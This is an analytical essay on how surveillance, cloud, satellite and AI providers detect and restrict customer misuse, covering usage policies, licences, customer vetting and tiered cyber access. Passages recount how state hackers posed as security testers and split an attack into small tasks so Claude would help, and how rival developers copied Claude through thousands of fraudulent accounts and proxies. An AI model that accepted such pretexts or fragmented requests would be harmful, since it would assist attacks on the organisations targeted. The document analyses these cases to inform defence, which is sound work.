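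Cellebrite says it reviews every country it works in at least once a year, using indexes of democracy, human rights and the rule of law, and that since 2020 it has voluntarily stopped selling in more than 60 countries. Serbia must have passed these reviews, but a country's score is little help in predicting what a particular police station will do with a particular phone. Cellebrite has not explained whether it can observe this.

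### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft's terms prohibit using its Azure cloud platform for mass surveillance of civilians. In early 2025, press reports linked Azure to the Israeli military's operations in Gaza, and Microsoft employees protested. The company investigated with help from an outside firm, interviewing dozens of employees and reading documents. In May, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had found no evidence that its technology had harmed people in Gaza or that Israel's defence ministry had broken the terms.

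In the same statement, Microsoft said it could not see software that customers ran on their own servers, or the Israeli government's cloud operations with other providers. Neither gap explains what the review missed, because the data at issue was on Microsoft's own servers.

On August 6, 2025, the Guardian and two Israeli outlets reported that Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The reporters had interviewed 11 Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources and obtained internal Microsoft documents. According to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, the unit's own servers had room for the calls of tens of thousands of suspects. It aimed to store "a million calls an hour" on Azure. By July 2025, Microsoft's Dutch servers held 11,500 terabytes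 of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio, though the documents did not show how much of it belonged to Unit 8200. Three intelligence sources said the unit had used the recordings to plan airstrikes. Others said the system had saved Israeli lives by revealing planned attacks.

Microsoft replied that it had not known about the surveillance and that its work with Unit 8200 concerned cybersecurity. But its engineers had been in daily contact with the unit while building it a separate area of Azure. One intelligence source said the unit did not officially tell executives at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary what the data was, but did tell them that it consisted of audio files and no longer fitted on the army's servers. "You don't have to be a genius to figure it out", the source said. Microsoft also had a reason not to ask, since it expected the partnership to bring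 in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years.

Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review. On September 25, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the review had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's report, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft had therefore disabled some of the ministry's storage and AI subscriptions. The rest of the relationship continued, including cybersecurity work.

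The investigators used Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents and messages, and never opened the customer's files. On Grossman and Hart's view, owning the servers might have given Microsoft a right to inspect them, but it had promised its customers privacy.

Microsoft already held much of this evidence in May. The difference was probably that investigators now knew what to look for. Smith thanked the Guardian for its reporting and acknowledged that some of the newspaper's sources had information Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments.

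Microsoft's switch-off came too late to affect the recordings, which Unit 8200 seems to have moved out of the Netherlands about seven weeks earlier, within days of the August article. The unit planned to put them on Amazon's cloud, according to intelligence sources cited in the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Israel/OPT*. Neither Amazon nor the army commented.

Amazon might have found it harder to do what Microsoft did. Amazon and Google provide cloud services to the Israeli government under a contract called Project Nimbus. The Wire's *‘No restrictions’ and a secret ‘wink’* reports that, according to leaked finance ministry documents, the contract bars both companies from restricting how Israel uses their products, even if the use breaches their terms of service. Google has said that the ministries using Nimbus agree to comply with its terms. Both could be true, because a customer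 can accept rules that the provider has promised not to enforce. It is not known whether the recordings ended up under this contract.

Microsoft's inquiry continued into 2026. In May the head of Microsoft Israel, Alon Haimovich, left after an investigation into the subsidiary's work with the defence ministry, and Microsoft France took over managing the subsidiary, according to Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*. That month EFF, an American digital rights group, joined Amnesty and others in calling on Microsoft to publish its findings.

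Microsoft published a final account, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, in June, with its findings unchanged since September. The account adds that the ministry had a chance to show that its use of the disabled services complied with the terms. It also announces closer checks before national security contracts and periodic reviews of how Microsoft applies its policies when circumstances change. Employees get more guidance and a channel for reporting concerns anonymously. Microsoft is also re-examining how it handles security clearances in some countries, presumably because employees with clearances may know things about a customer that they cannot tell headquarters.

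The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* notes that nobody examined the contents of the military data and that the summary does not mention the departures in Israel. The new measures don't let Microsoft see any more of what its customers store, but they should make it more likely that someone asks difficult questions before signing a contract, or that an engineer who hears about audio files tells a superior. That would have been useful in 2021 if the superior had been willing to listen.

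### Starlink on both sides of the front

Customers of Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's company SpaceX, usually buy the dish but lease the connection, which works only as long as SpaceX's satellites accept the dish. A 2025 version of Starlink's terms for American customers describes the service as "not designed or intended" for use with weapons. It confines use to authorised locations, forbids mounting a dish on any aircraft without written consent and lets SpaceX end service for a violation without notice. Unlike Microsoft, SpaceX can learn a good deal without opening customers' files, because a dish's position and speed may be enough to reveal a breach.

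Ukraine had its own agreement with SpaceX and came to depend on Starlink after the Russian invasion of 2022. Breaking Defense's *SpaceX didn’t intend that Starlink be weaponized by Ukraine* (2023) reported that in February 2023 SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said Ukraine had used the service in ways that were "not part of any agreement". She accepted its use for military communications but objected to its use for controlling attack drones. She said the contract was for humanitarian purposes such as connecting hospitals, banks and families. The Institute of Mass Information's *SpaceX curbed Ukraine's use of Starlink internet for drones* reported that she also said SpaceX could limit such use and had already done so, but she would not say how.

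Communications are hard to separate from weapons, because a message directing artillery fire is both. SpaceX still drew a line between the two, and Ukraine accepted it for lack of a viable alternative, according to Fortune (2023).

SpaceX could also limit use by leaving an area without service. Musk disclosed in September 2023 that he had refused an emergency request from Ukraine for coverage as far as Sevastopol, in Russian-occupied Crimea, apparently to attack the Russian fleet. Fortune (2023) quotes him as saying that SpaceX "did not deactivate anything", because the region had never had service. The effect on Ukraine was the same as if service had been cut off, but Musk's position was closer to that of a canton refusing new recruits than to that of one recalling a regiment.

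SpaceX had never agreed to serve Russian troops, but in February 2024 a Ukrainian news site reported that they had Starlink terminals at the front, and Ukraine's military intelligence confirmed it the next day. Ukrainska Pravda's *Musk denies direct or indirect sale of Starlink to Russia* (2024) reports that the terminals came through intermediaries in third countries. Musk replied that, to the best of SpaceX's knowledge, nobody had sold any to Russia directly or indirectly. The company's policy, as quoted in Telangana Today, was to investigate reports of unauthorised use and deactivate a terminal if it confirmed them.

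This policy worked badly at the front line. The Russians had registered their terminals in the names of front men and were using them in occupied parts of Ukraine, near Ukrainian soldiers with the same equipment. SpaceX could see where a terminal was, but not who was using it. Shutting off every terminal in a contested area would have risked disconnecting the Ukrainians too. The UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Russia reportedly using Starlink in Ukraine* (2024) adds that the Russians could make their terminals hard to exclude, and that SpaceX might be reluctant to police terminal locations strictly.

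Russian use continued for two more years. By the end of 2025 the Russians were attaching terminals to drones that could strike up to 80 kilometres behind the front. On January 25, 2026, the Ukrainian radio expert Serhii Beskrestnov reported that they might be doing the same with Shahed attack drones, according to *Starlink registration*. Ukraine and SpaceX then drew up a list of legitimate terminals instead of searching for Russian ones one by one, and on February 5 SpaceX cut off every unlisted terminal in Ukraine.

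*Countering russian drones*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, explains how to get a terminal on the list. Soldiers register through the military system DELTA and businesses through the government portal Diia. Civilians take their identity documents to a service centre, and anyone with more than one terminal has to bring them all. SpaceX also shuts off any terminal that travels faster than 90 kilometres per hour, no matter who registered it, which rules out most uses on drones.

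SpaceX knew the accounts, but it could not have compiled the list without the Ukrainian government, which knew which people and units were real. Honest users had to register and might then wait up to 48 hours for a connection. OSW (2026), a Polish research institute, reports that Russian communications deteriorated, while the vast majority of Ukrainian users had registered in time.

To get around the block, the Russians soon tried to recruit Ukrainian citizens to register terminals for them. One investigator thought they might also be able to change serial numbers. Kolomychenko (2026), in *How Will the Loss of Starlink and Telegram Impact Russia’s Military?*, expected slower communications and trouble with drone video, but no collapse, because the army still had radios and fibre-optic cables.

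### Do outsiders usually find the misuse?

| Provider | Who brought the misuse to light | What the provider could see | What it cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSO Group | Reporters and Amnesty | Metadata, unless the customer cooperated | Six unnamed customers in 2022–23 and one in 2024 |
| Paragon | WhatsApp, then Citizen Lab | Apparently no logs without the customer's consent | Its Italian contracts, by its own account |
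| Cellebrite | A journalist and Amnesty | Unknown | Use by unnamed Serbian customers |
| Microsoft | Reporters with inside sources | Its own business records | Some storage and AI subscriptions |
| SpaceX (Russian use) | Ukrainian press, military intelligence and a radio expert | Accounts, positions and speeds | All unregistered terminals in Ukraine |

Outsiders exposed the misuse in all five cases. Even Shotwell referred to reports about Ukraine's drones when she objected to them in 2023. But these are only the publicly known cases, and a provider that catches a customer itself has little reason to announce it. NSO's own checks may have led to some of its seven or so terminations, but outsiders can't tell.

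SpaceX's action in Myanmar may be a counterexample. In a statement reproduced in *Starlink’s Commitment to Compliance & Misuse Prevention*, the company said it had "proactively identified and disabled" more than 2,500 Starlink kits near suspected scam centres. It did not say what prompted it to look there, so an outside report may have come first. But SpaceX could notice from its own data that terminals were clustered around a known compound.

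Anthropic is a better counterexample. It could describe S2T's profiling because the requests passed through its own systems, where it could read them. The claim about outsiders therefore seems to hold mainly for providers that cannot see the content of their customers' activity or have promised not to look at it.

Those providers depend on other people's evidence to discover misuse. Spyware leaves evidence on victims' phones, and WhatsApp could detect attacks on its own users. Ukrainians had evidence from the drones used against them. Palestinians whose calls Unit 8200 had stored in the Netherlands had nothing to examine, and the recordings became known only because people inside Microsoft and Israeli intelligence talked. A provider that relies on outsiders to report misuse will hear least about the kinds that leave no trace with the victim.

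How much a cut-off hurt a customer depended largely on what else it could use. Unit 8200 moved its recordings, and the Russian army resorted to older equipment. Ukraine had no comparable substitute for Starlink in 2023, so SpaceX had more power over Ukraine, which it wanted to help, than Microsoft had over Unit 8200, which had broken its rules.

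## Usage terms for AI models: what they forbid and whom they bind

An AI developer's usage policy is part of its contract with customers. Klyman's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) surveyed the policies of 30 developers, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since rewritten theirs. Anthropic's current policy took effect on November 12, 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*. OpenAI's took effect on November 20, and Google's dates from December 2024. Moonshot AI, the Beijing developer of the Kimi models, introduced its current terms for the Kimi chatbot in August 2026.

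### Bans, conditions and rules for businesses

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* begins with bans that apply to every user and product, including bans on developing weapons, writing malware, running fake accounts and tracking people without their consent. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) cover similar ground, and Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) does so more briefly. Moonshot AI's *Kimi Terms of Services* (2026) also forbid fraud and hacking, but many of their bans protect the Chinese state or public morals. Users may not create content that opposes the basic principles of the constitution, disparages "heroes and martyrs", or contains gossip or exaggerated headlines.

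A second layer allows risky uses on certain conditions. Anthropic lists eleven areas, including medicine, lending and hiring, in which a qualified person must review the model's recommendation before anyone relies on it. The person affected must also be told that AI was used. Favorable decisions don't need review, so an insurer can let Claude approve a claim without it, but not reject one. Anthropic's 2025 *Usage policy update* applied these conditions only when consumers saw the output, but they now also cover an employer who uses Claude internally to rank job applicants.

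OpenAI deals with the same problem in one clause that forbids automating high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review. Google's equivalent clause applies only to automated decisions that harm someone's rights, so it too leaves out favourable decisions.

Businesses that build products on a model must follow additional rules. A business that runs a chatbot on Claude must tell users that they are talking to an AI. Anyone who builds an agent, a system that acts through tools or a browser, must ensure that its actions comply with Anthropic's policy. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024) barred developers from aiming their apps at under-18s and from using the models in clinical practice.

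### Training a rival model

All four companies limit how customers can use their models to develop other models. Training a model on another model's answers, known as distillation, can give it some of the other model's abilities at a fraction of the cost.

Anthropic's ban is the broadest in one respect, because it forbids training any AI model on Claude's outputs without permission, even if the model doesn't compete with Claude. A shop would need permission to use Claude's answers to train a small program that sorts customer emails. OpenAI's *Business terms* have expressly allowed customers to train such programs, as long as they don't distribute them.

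OpenAI's policy of November 2026 is more detailed about models meant to replace its own. Customers may not use OpenAI's models to write training tasks for such a model, grade its answers or filter its training data, even if somebody else does the training. They may use OpenAI's models for evaluation and benchmarking, but may not later use evaluation results for training. Evaluation and benchmarking were also the purposes OpenAI's communications chief cited in 2025 to defend the company's use of Claude.

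OpenAI explains that distillation can pass on a model's capabilities without its safeguards. The ban also protects OpenAI's business. The two motives are hard to separate, since a copy capable enough to be dangerous would usually also be a competitor.

### Four versions of the same ban

| Company | Surveillance | Cyberattack | Training other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No tracking people without consent, even through data already collected; no building surveillance tools | No finding or exploiting weaknesses without the system owner's authorisation | No training any model on outputs without permission |
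| OpenAI | No unauthorised monitoring or profiling with private information; no inferring sensitive attributes | No breaching another's system | No help with training a substitute for OpenAI's models |
| Google | No content that tracks or monitors people without consent | No content that facilitates malware, phishing or harm to others' services | No developing competing models |
| Moonshot AI | No illegal collection or disclosure of personal information | No illegal intrusion, supplying tools for it or knowingly helping intruders | No developing competing products or models |

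Of these terms, OpenAI's most clearly cover the advertising agency that sorts posts by town and political leaning for a ministry, because they forbid classifying individuals in ways that infer sensitive attributes, whoever the client is.

Under Anthropic's wording, the answer depends partly on what the agency delivers. A list of named opposition supporters would clearly breach the policy. If the agency delivered only the number of supporters in each town, it could point out that the policy permits "aggregated or anonymized analysis". That exception does not apply if the analysis serves a forbidden purpose, so someone would have to find out why the ministry wanted the numbers.

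Google's ban is a few words long, and the agency could argue that sorting one batch of old posts is neither tracking nor monitoring. Moonshot's terms would catch the agency before it had sorted anything, since users must obtain consent or anonymise personal information before uploading it. The soft-drink survey would break that rule too if the comments carried their writers' names. (The agency would need a different contract with Moonshot in any case, because the Kimi terms cover only personal uses such as learning and entertainment.)

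### How the duties pass down

Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) are a contract between Anthropic and any individual who signs up for Claude directly, and they include the usage policy. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) work the same way for ChatGPT. The arrangement is more complicated when people use a model through other companies.

The agency might turn its sorting system into an app and sell subscriptions, including one to the ministry. If the app runs on Claude through a cloud company, the agency pays that company but may still have obligations to Claude's developer, Anthropic. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* contain rules for customers who use Claude on Amazon's Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI.

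A reseller can also write its own terms. Databricks, an American data company that offers Moonshot's models, binds both its customers and their "Authorized Users", and can suspend either if it reasonably suspects a breach. Its special terms for Kimi prohibit only developing competing products and removing copyright or similar notices. Any ban on surveillance would have to be in the customer's general agreement with Databricks.

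The agency then has to pass the rules on to its subscribers through its own terms of service. It has reason to, because the model's developer can hold it responsible for what subscribers do. Google's 2024 terms, for example, made developers who used its services responsible for the use of generated content by anyone they shared it with.

The ministry's staff, at the end of the chain, have at most agreed to the agency's terms. Anthropic says its policy covers them too, but a contract normally binds only those who have agreed to it. The staff may not even know the policy exists, because Anthropic lets developers disclose that a product uses AI without naming Anthropic.

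The claim to cover end users is still useful to Anthropic because, if the ministry uses the app to profile voters, the agency can't argue that the rules applied only to its own employees. Anthropic can suspend the agency's account, and the agency can cut off the ministry to save the account. This works well when the agency is honest and values the account more than the ministry's subscription, but badly when the agency built the product for the forbidden use, as BBS did with its Malaysian election platform.

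OpenAI required developers to register their applications until November 2022, when it switched to automated and manual monitoring, according to the changelog at the end of its policy. The policy of November 2026 brings back prior approval, but only for services that give third parties direct access to OpenAI's models, not for ordinary apps that use a model for their own features. The distinction makes sense because a comment-sorting app can restrict what its subscribers ask for, while a service that passes on every request lets them use the model for nearly anything it can do.

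### Honest and dishonest users with the same request

Anthropic's rule allows customers to use a model to look for weaknesses in a computer system only with the system owner's authorisation. A security tester hired by a company to break into its payroll system therefore complies, but a thief who asks the model for the same help doesn't. However, the authorisation is probably a letter in somebody's files, and the thief can claim to have one too. The Chinese state-sponsored hackers who used Claude against about 30 organisations in 2025 posed as security staff carrying out a test, according to UNIAN's *Розробники чат-бота Claude заявили про першу у світі кібератаку за допомогою ШІ*.

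Anthropic's automatic filters may block security testers as well as attackers. The policy therefore states that a blocked request is not by itself a sign of a violation, and testers can apply for looser filters. Google's ban doesn't mention authorisation. A tester who writes a fake phishing email to see which employees fall for it produces the kind of content Google forbids. Google may make exceptions for educational purposes or a substantial public benefit, but the tester has to rely on Google's discretion.

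Political work raises a similar problem. A consultant might ask for twenty versions of a message about hospital closures, each for a different group of voters. The operator of a covert influence campaign might ask for the same twenty and post them under twenty invented names. OpenAI bans political campaigning and lobbying whether or not they involve deception, so the consultant appears to break the rules too.

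Neowin's *Anthropic updates policy to tackle new agentic AI risks* reports that in 2025 Anthropic replaced its own broad ban with narrower restrictions on deceptive or disruptive uses. The current policy forbids fake personas, hidden sponsorship and misleading people about how widely a view is held. The consultant can work within these rules. They also cover an influence campaign that makes only true statements but misleads people about who is speaking.

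OpenAI's rule is easier to apply because a reviewer can often recognise campaign material without knowing who will post it. Anthropic's rule is fairer to the consultant, but a reviewer who sees only the twenty messages can't tell whether anyone has broken it.

A permitted task is harder still to judge when it is one step of a forbidden project. Translating posts, sorting them by town and removing duplicates are routine jobs, but together they can produce a watch list. Policies can be worded to cover the separate steps. Anthropic forbids improving tools designed for banned surveillance, and OpenAI's training rules apply to people who only prepare the data.

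Such terms differ on what a user must know to be in breach. Moonshot forbids "knowingly" providing technical support to people who endanger network security. Anthropic's rule against improving surveillance tools has no such condition, so a freelancer who cleaned the agency's data in good faith might be in breach. A warning would then be more sensible than a ban, and Anthropic's policy allows either.

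A policy's wording does little to expose the project, though. SFist's *Anthropic Says Its AI Chatbot Was Used By Chinese Hackers* (2025) describes how the hackers also divided their operation, all of which the policy already banned, into small tasks so that Claude would treat the work as legitimate.

### Should a rule turn on content, purpose or effect?

A rule about content resembles Hesse-Darmstadt's list of countries where its regiment could not serve. A filter can apply the rule to each request without knowing anything about the user. But it blocks security testers as well as criminals, and it lets through steps of a harmful task that look harmless on their own.

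Usage terms should ban material based on its content, regardless of the user's purpose, when no purpose could justify it. OpenAI bans sexual abuse material involving children whether or not AI generated any part of it, and Anthropic bans sexualising children even in fiction.

Most disputed cases involve material with both good and bad uses, and for these a rule about purpose better separates what should be allowed from what should be forbidden. Such a rule has the same weakness as the Swiss alliance with France, because the customer knows its own purpose best and can misstate it.

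A rule based on the effect of a use avoids arguments over motives. Anthropic, for example, lets an insurer approve claims without human review but not reject them. The insurer can follow this rule because it knows how a decision affects the claimant as soon as the decision is made. With hacking or propaganda, the effect may become clear only after the damage is done. In those cases, effect is a better guide to how severely a provider should respond than to whether it should allow the request.

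For work such as security testing, the best arrangement is probably a policy based on purpose with filters based on content, provided that someone can correct the filters' mistakes. A tester who is wrongly blocked then loses some time, which is less harmful than a rule that forbids security testing altogether.

### Licences for models that anyone can download

The developer's only rules for a downloaded model are those in the model's licence. Klyman's survey cited research showing that developers were increasingly attaching a standard set of banned uses to such licences. Some still attach bans, including the Chinese developer MiniMax, whose licence incorporates a prohibited-uses policy. Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) extends its bans to modified versions of the models and forbids users to let others misuse them.

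Moonshot chose differently for Kimi K3, whose weights it released in July 2026. The licence on the model's download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3*, lists no banned uses and requires only that users comply with applicable laws. The ministry could run K3 on its own machines to compile a watch list without breaching the licence, provided its country's law allowed this. If the licence banned this use, Moonshot could complain, but only if it learned about the watch list. Bans probably have the most effect on companies that would be embarrassed to break them.

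The K3 licence has stricter commercial terms. Companies that sell access to language models and have group revenue above $20 million over 12 months need a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* calls this threshold "comically low", because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. The clause looks designed to bring in revenue, but it also gives Moonshot a chance to impose usage rules on large resellers. It doesn't apply to a ministry that uses the model internally.

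The licence also lets people modify K3 and sell what they make from it, and it does not ban them from competing with Moonshot. People who use the Kimi chatbot, or a Kimi model through Databricks, may not use it to develop a competitor, so the limits on competing depend on how a customer gets the model.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the removal of hacking data

A developer can also try to make a published model worse at the forbidden task. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with cyberattacks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that British and American government institutes tested the model and found that it assisted with offensive operations "without pushback".

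In October 2026, Moonshot announced that it had removed material related to cyberattacks from the training of K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) explains that the model's hacking ability had grown during training although nobody had tried to teach it to hack. Moonshot traced the ability to security-related content in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. It removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

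Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the cuts. The test used recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, a compiled copy of the program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choosing. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives these results:

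| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. They undid only about a sixth of the improvement since K3, and the released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as its predecessor. Most of a model's ability to attack software seems to come from general coding skill, so a developer probably could not remove much more of that ability without making the model worse at programming.

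The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that Moonshot does not want its open weights to push the limits of what any AI model can do in hacking. K3.1 Pro meets that standard if it stays behind the best closed models, which Moonshot says it does. The standard does little to protect the victims of attackers who have no access to those closed models.

Unlike a ban in a licence, the cuts also limit people who never read the terms or intend to ignore them. They are not permanent, since anyone with enough computing power and suitable data could try to train the missing skill back in, and K3's licence expressly allowed this. The cuts also limit security testers as much as attackers. Moonshot argues that open models help organisations secure old software that is rarely reviewed, and these organisations now have a weaker tool for doing so.

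## Vetting customers before they get access to a model

Moonshot weakened Kimi K3.1 Pro for everyone because it could not choose who would download it. A developer that runs its own model can keep the model's full abilities and decide which customers may use them. To do so, it has to vet customers by checking who they are, who owns them and what they want the model for. Banks call a similar process "know your customer", or KYC.

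### What each check proves

| Check | What a pass shows | What stays unknown | Cost to an honest customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment details | Somebody can pay | Whether the payer is the user | Small, for anyone with a bank card |
| Identity document | A real person took part | Whom the person works for | Loss of privacy |
| Company registration | The company legally exists | Whether it does what it says | Paperwork, and a wait for new firms |
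| Ultimate ownership | Who could give the company orders | Who its clients are | Exclusion because of an owner's country |
| Sanctions lists | The name is not on the list | Whether someone on the list is behind it | Delay for people with similar names |
| Stated purpose | What the customer has promised | Whether it will keep the promise | Revealing its plans, and liability for errors |

The advertising agency that sorts posts for a ministry would probably pass all six checks, and nobody would check the ministry, because it isn't the customer. The agency's payment card works, its directors have passports, and its owners are local people whom no government has sanctioned. It wrote on the form that it analyses customers' comments, which was true until the ministry hired it.

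Anthropic and OpenAI don't put every customer through all of this. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says the company asks for identification in "a few use cases", including access to certain capabilities. The user needs a physical passport, driving licence or identity card and may have to take a selfie. Someone verifying a business also gives its legal name, address and registration number. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* describes similar requirements. OpenAI may also compare a company's details with official business or tax registers and screen it for compliance risks, which would normally include sanctions.

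When OpenAI first described its scheme in 2025, one ID could verify a new organisation every 90 days, as Singh reported in Business Standard. Now each person can verify only one account or organisation. This limit may do more good than checking the ID, because a genuine passport shows little about its holder's intentions, while somebody who wants a thousand verified accounts has to find a thousand people. The limit can still fail if customers recruit others to register for them, as the Russians did when they had Ukrainians register Starlink terminals.

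A stated purpose has legal value, even though applicants can write what they like. Businesses that join OpenAI's programme for cybersecurity work promise that their answers are true and that they will report changes. OpenAI treats a false or outdated answer as a material breach. If the agency had signed such terms, OpenAI could end its access for hiding its work for the ministry, without arguing over whether sorting posts counts as surveillance.

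### Bans by country and by owner

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI offers its products in China. Some Chinese companies used Claude anyway through subsidiaries elsewhere, and The Decoder cites a Financial Times report on the growing number of such subsidiaries in Singapore. On September 4, 2025, Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* extended its restrictions to organisations controlled by owners in countries where it doesn't sell, wherever those organisations operate. This includes any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in those countries.

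Suppose a Beijing company owns 60% of a holding company in Singapore, which owns 60% of a design studio in Lisbon. The Beijing company's share of the studio is only 36%, but it controls the studio through the holding company. A check that only multiplied the percentages would miss the studio, although the rule's wording about control seems to cover it.

Anthropic's main reason was that Chinese law can force companies to share data or help the intelligence services, whatever their staff want. It also feared that these companies would use Claude to train rival models. The rule therefore depends on what an owner could make a company do, so the studio can't gain access by behaving well. Anthropic also loses business under the rule, and Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) reports that an Anthropic executive acknowledged an effect on revenue.

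Finding out who owns a company is harder than writing the ownership rule. Anthropic does not list owners among the details a business must have ready for verification, so it presumably looks them up or relies on what customers tell it. Company registers vary in how much ownership information they include.

### The copying of Claude through 24,000 accounts

In February 2026 Anthropic announced that three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had got past its restrictions. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude so they could train their own models on the answers.

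| Company | Exchanges | What it wanted from Claude | What gave it away |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and harmless replies to politically sensitive questions | Request data that led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, computer vision and the use of tools | Request data that matched senior employees' public profiles |
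| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and the use of tools | Request data, infrastructure, and timing that fitted its product plans |

None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the accusation. The evidence is Anthropic's own, although it says other companies had in some cases seen the same actors on their platforms. Fortune (2026) asked where copying ends and standard industry practice begins. Anthropic calls distillation legitimate when, for example, a developer makes a smaller version of its own model. But the three companies would have broken Anthropic's terms whatever they used Claude for, because Anthropic did not sell to them and the accounts were fraudulent.

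The copying went through proxy services, which resell access to Claude without Anthropic's consent. These services spread their traffic over many accounts on Anthropic's API and cloud platforms. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of other customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

The 24,000 accounts averaged about 700 exchanges each, roughly a third of what the advertising agency would need to sort its 50,000 posts, so few of the accounts had to look unusual. Anthropic found the campaigns by comparing accounts, which kept sending variations of the same prompts. DeepSeek's accounts also followed the same timing and shared payment methods. Payment details are a poor way to screen a new customer, but here they helped show that seemingly separate customers were connected.

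The fraudsters most often exploited accounts for education, security research and start-ups. Anthropic has since tightened verification for all three. This will inconvenience honest students and founders, who tend to have the least paperwork.

The case also shows how a reseller can defeat vetting, because vetting covers only the account holder. One remedy is to require end users to apply to the provider themselves. In Anthropic's programme for security professionals, people who use Claude through another company's coding tool must apply to Anthropic directly and link their account on the tool. This depends on the tool's maker cooperating, which an unauthorised reseller has strong reasons not to do.

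A ban on Chinese-owned companies evidently did not slow MiniMax much. Anthropic discovered MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

### Stronger cyber abilities for vetted customers

Anthropic's generally available models block most cybersecurity work, according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). In April 2026 the company gave a small group of organisations access to Claude Mythos, its most capable model family for hacking, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had anything similar. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) reports that Project Glasswing began with about 50 participants, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Google. In June Anthropic added 150 more,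 among them power, water and healthcare companies and reportedly NATO.

Anthropic had a separate programme that loosened the filters on its other models for vetted security teams. In October it merged the two programmes into one with three tiers, which its *Cyber Verification Program* sets out.

| | Defense | Red Team | Specialized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Investigating attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Authorised break-in tests and writing code that exploits flaws | The same for power grids, flight systems and other critical systems |
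| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations whose testers mainly do offensive work | Organisations authorised to test such systems |
| Who decides | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic, with the US government |
| Users per organisation | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |

Applicants for the Red Team tier must show that they are what they claim to be. An established testing firm can cite a recognised accreditation or a recent credit in the public catalogue of software flaws. A smaller firm without either needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with certificates, and a recent report or client reference. Even then, it may not use the programme on clients' systems until Anthropic separately approves that service.

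Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports tests in which a model's success at cyber operations depended heavily on the user's access tier, which reflects what Anthropic believes about the user. Anthropic had Claude Opus 5.5 attempt ten simulated multistage operations, five times each. Without special access, the filters stopped all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With Defense access, they interrupted 46 and the other four succeeded. With Red Team access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34 (68%).

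OpenAI began a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares the programme's levels of access using a flaw that was already public. The ordinary model refused to write code exploiting the flaw. For a vetted user, the same model wrote the code and a vulnerable server to try it on, but would not attack a live address. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which is for a smaller group doing authorised break-in tests, also prepared the live attack. OpenAI said it meant this first version to refuse less than GPT-5.5, not to be much more capable.

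Individuals who want OpenAI's trusted cyber access must show government ID. Since September 2026 they have also had to log in with a hardware-backed passkey, a credential stored on a physical device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Those who don't can still use ChatGPT with ordinary access. In April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) described a goal of expanding to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, which doesn't show how many people OpenAI had admitted.

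### Biology programmes

OpenAI's biology programmes are open only to organisations. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* covers OpenAI's general models and requires a research purpose that fits the applicant's institutional mission. Its terms call for channels for reporting misconduct, controls against rogue insiders and a named person who oversees access. The organisation must report any suspected misuse to OpenAI within 24 hours.

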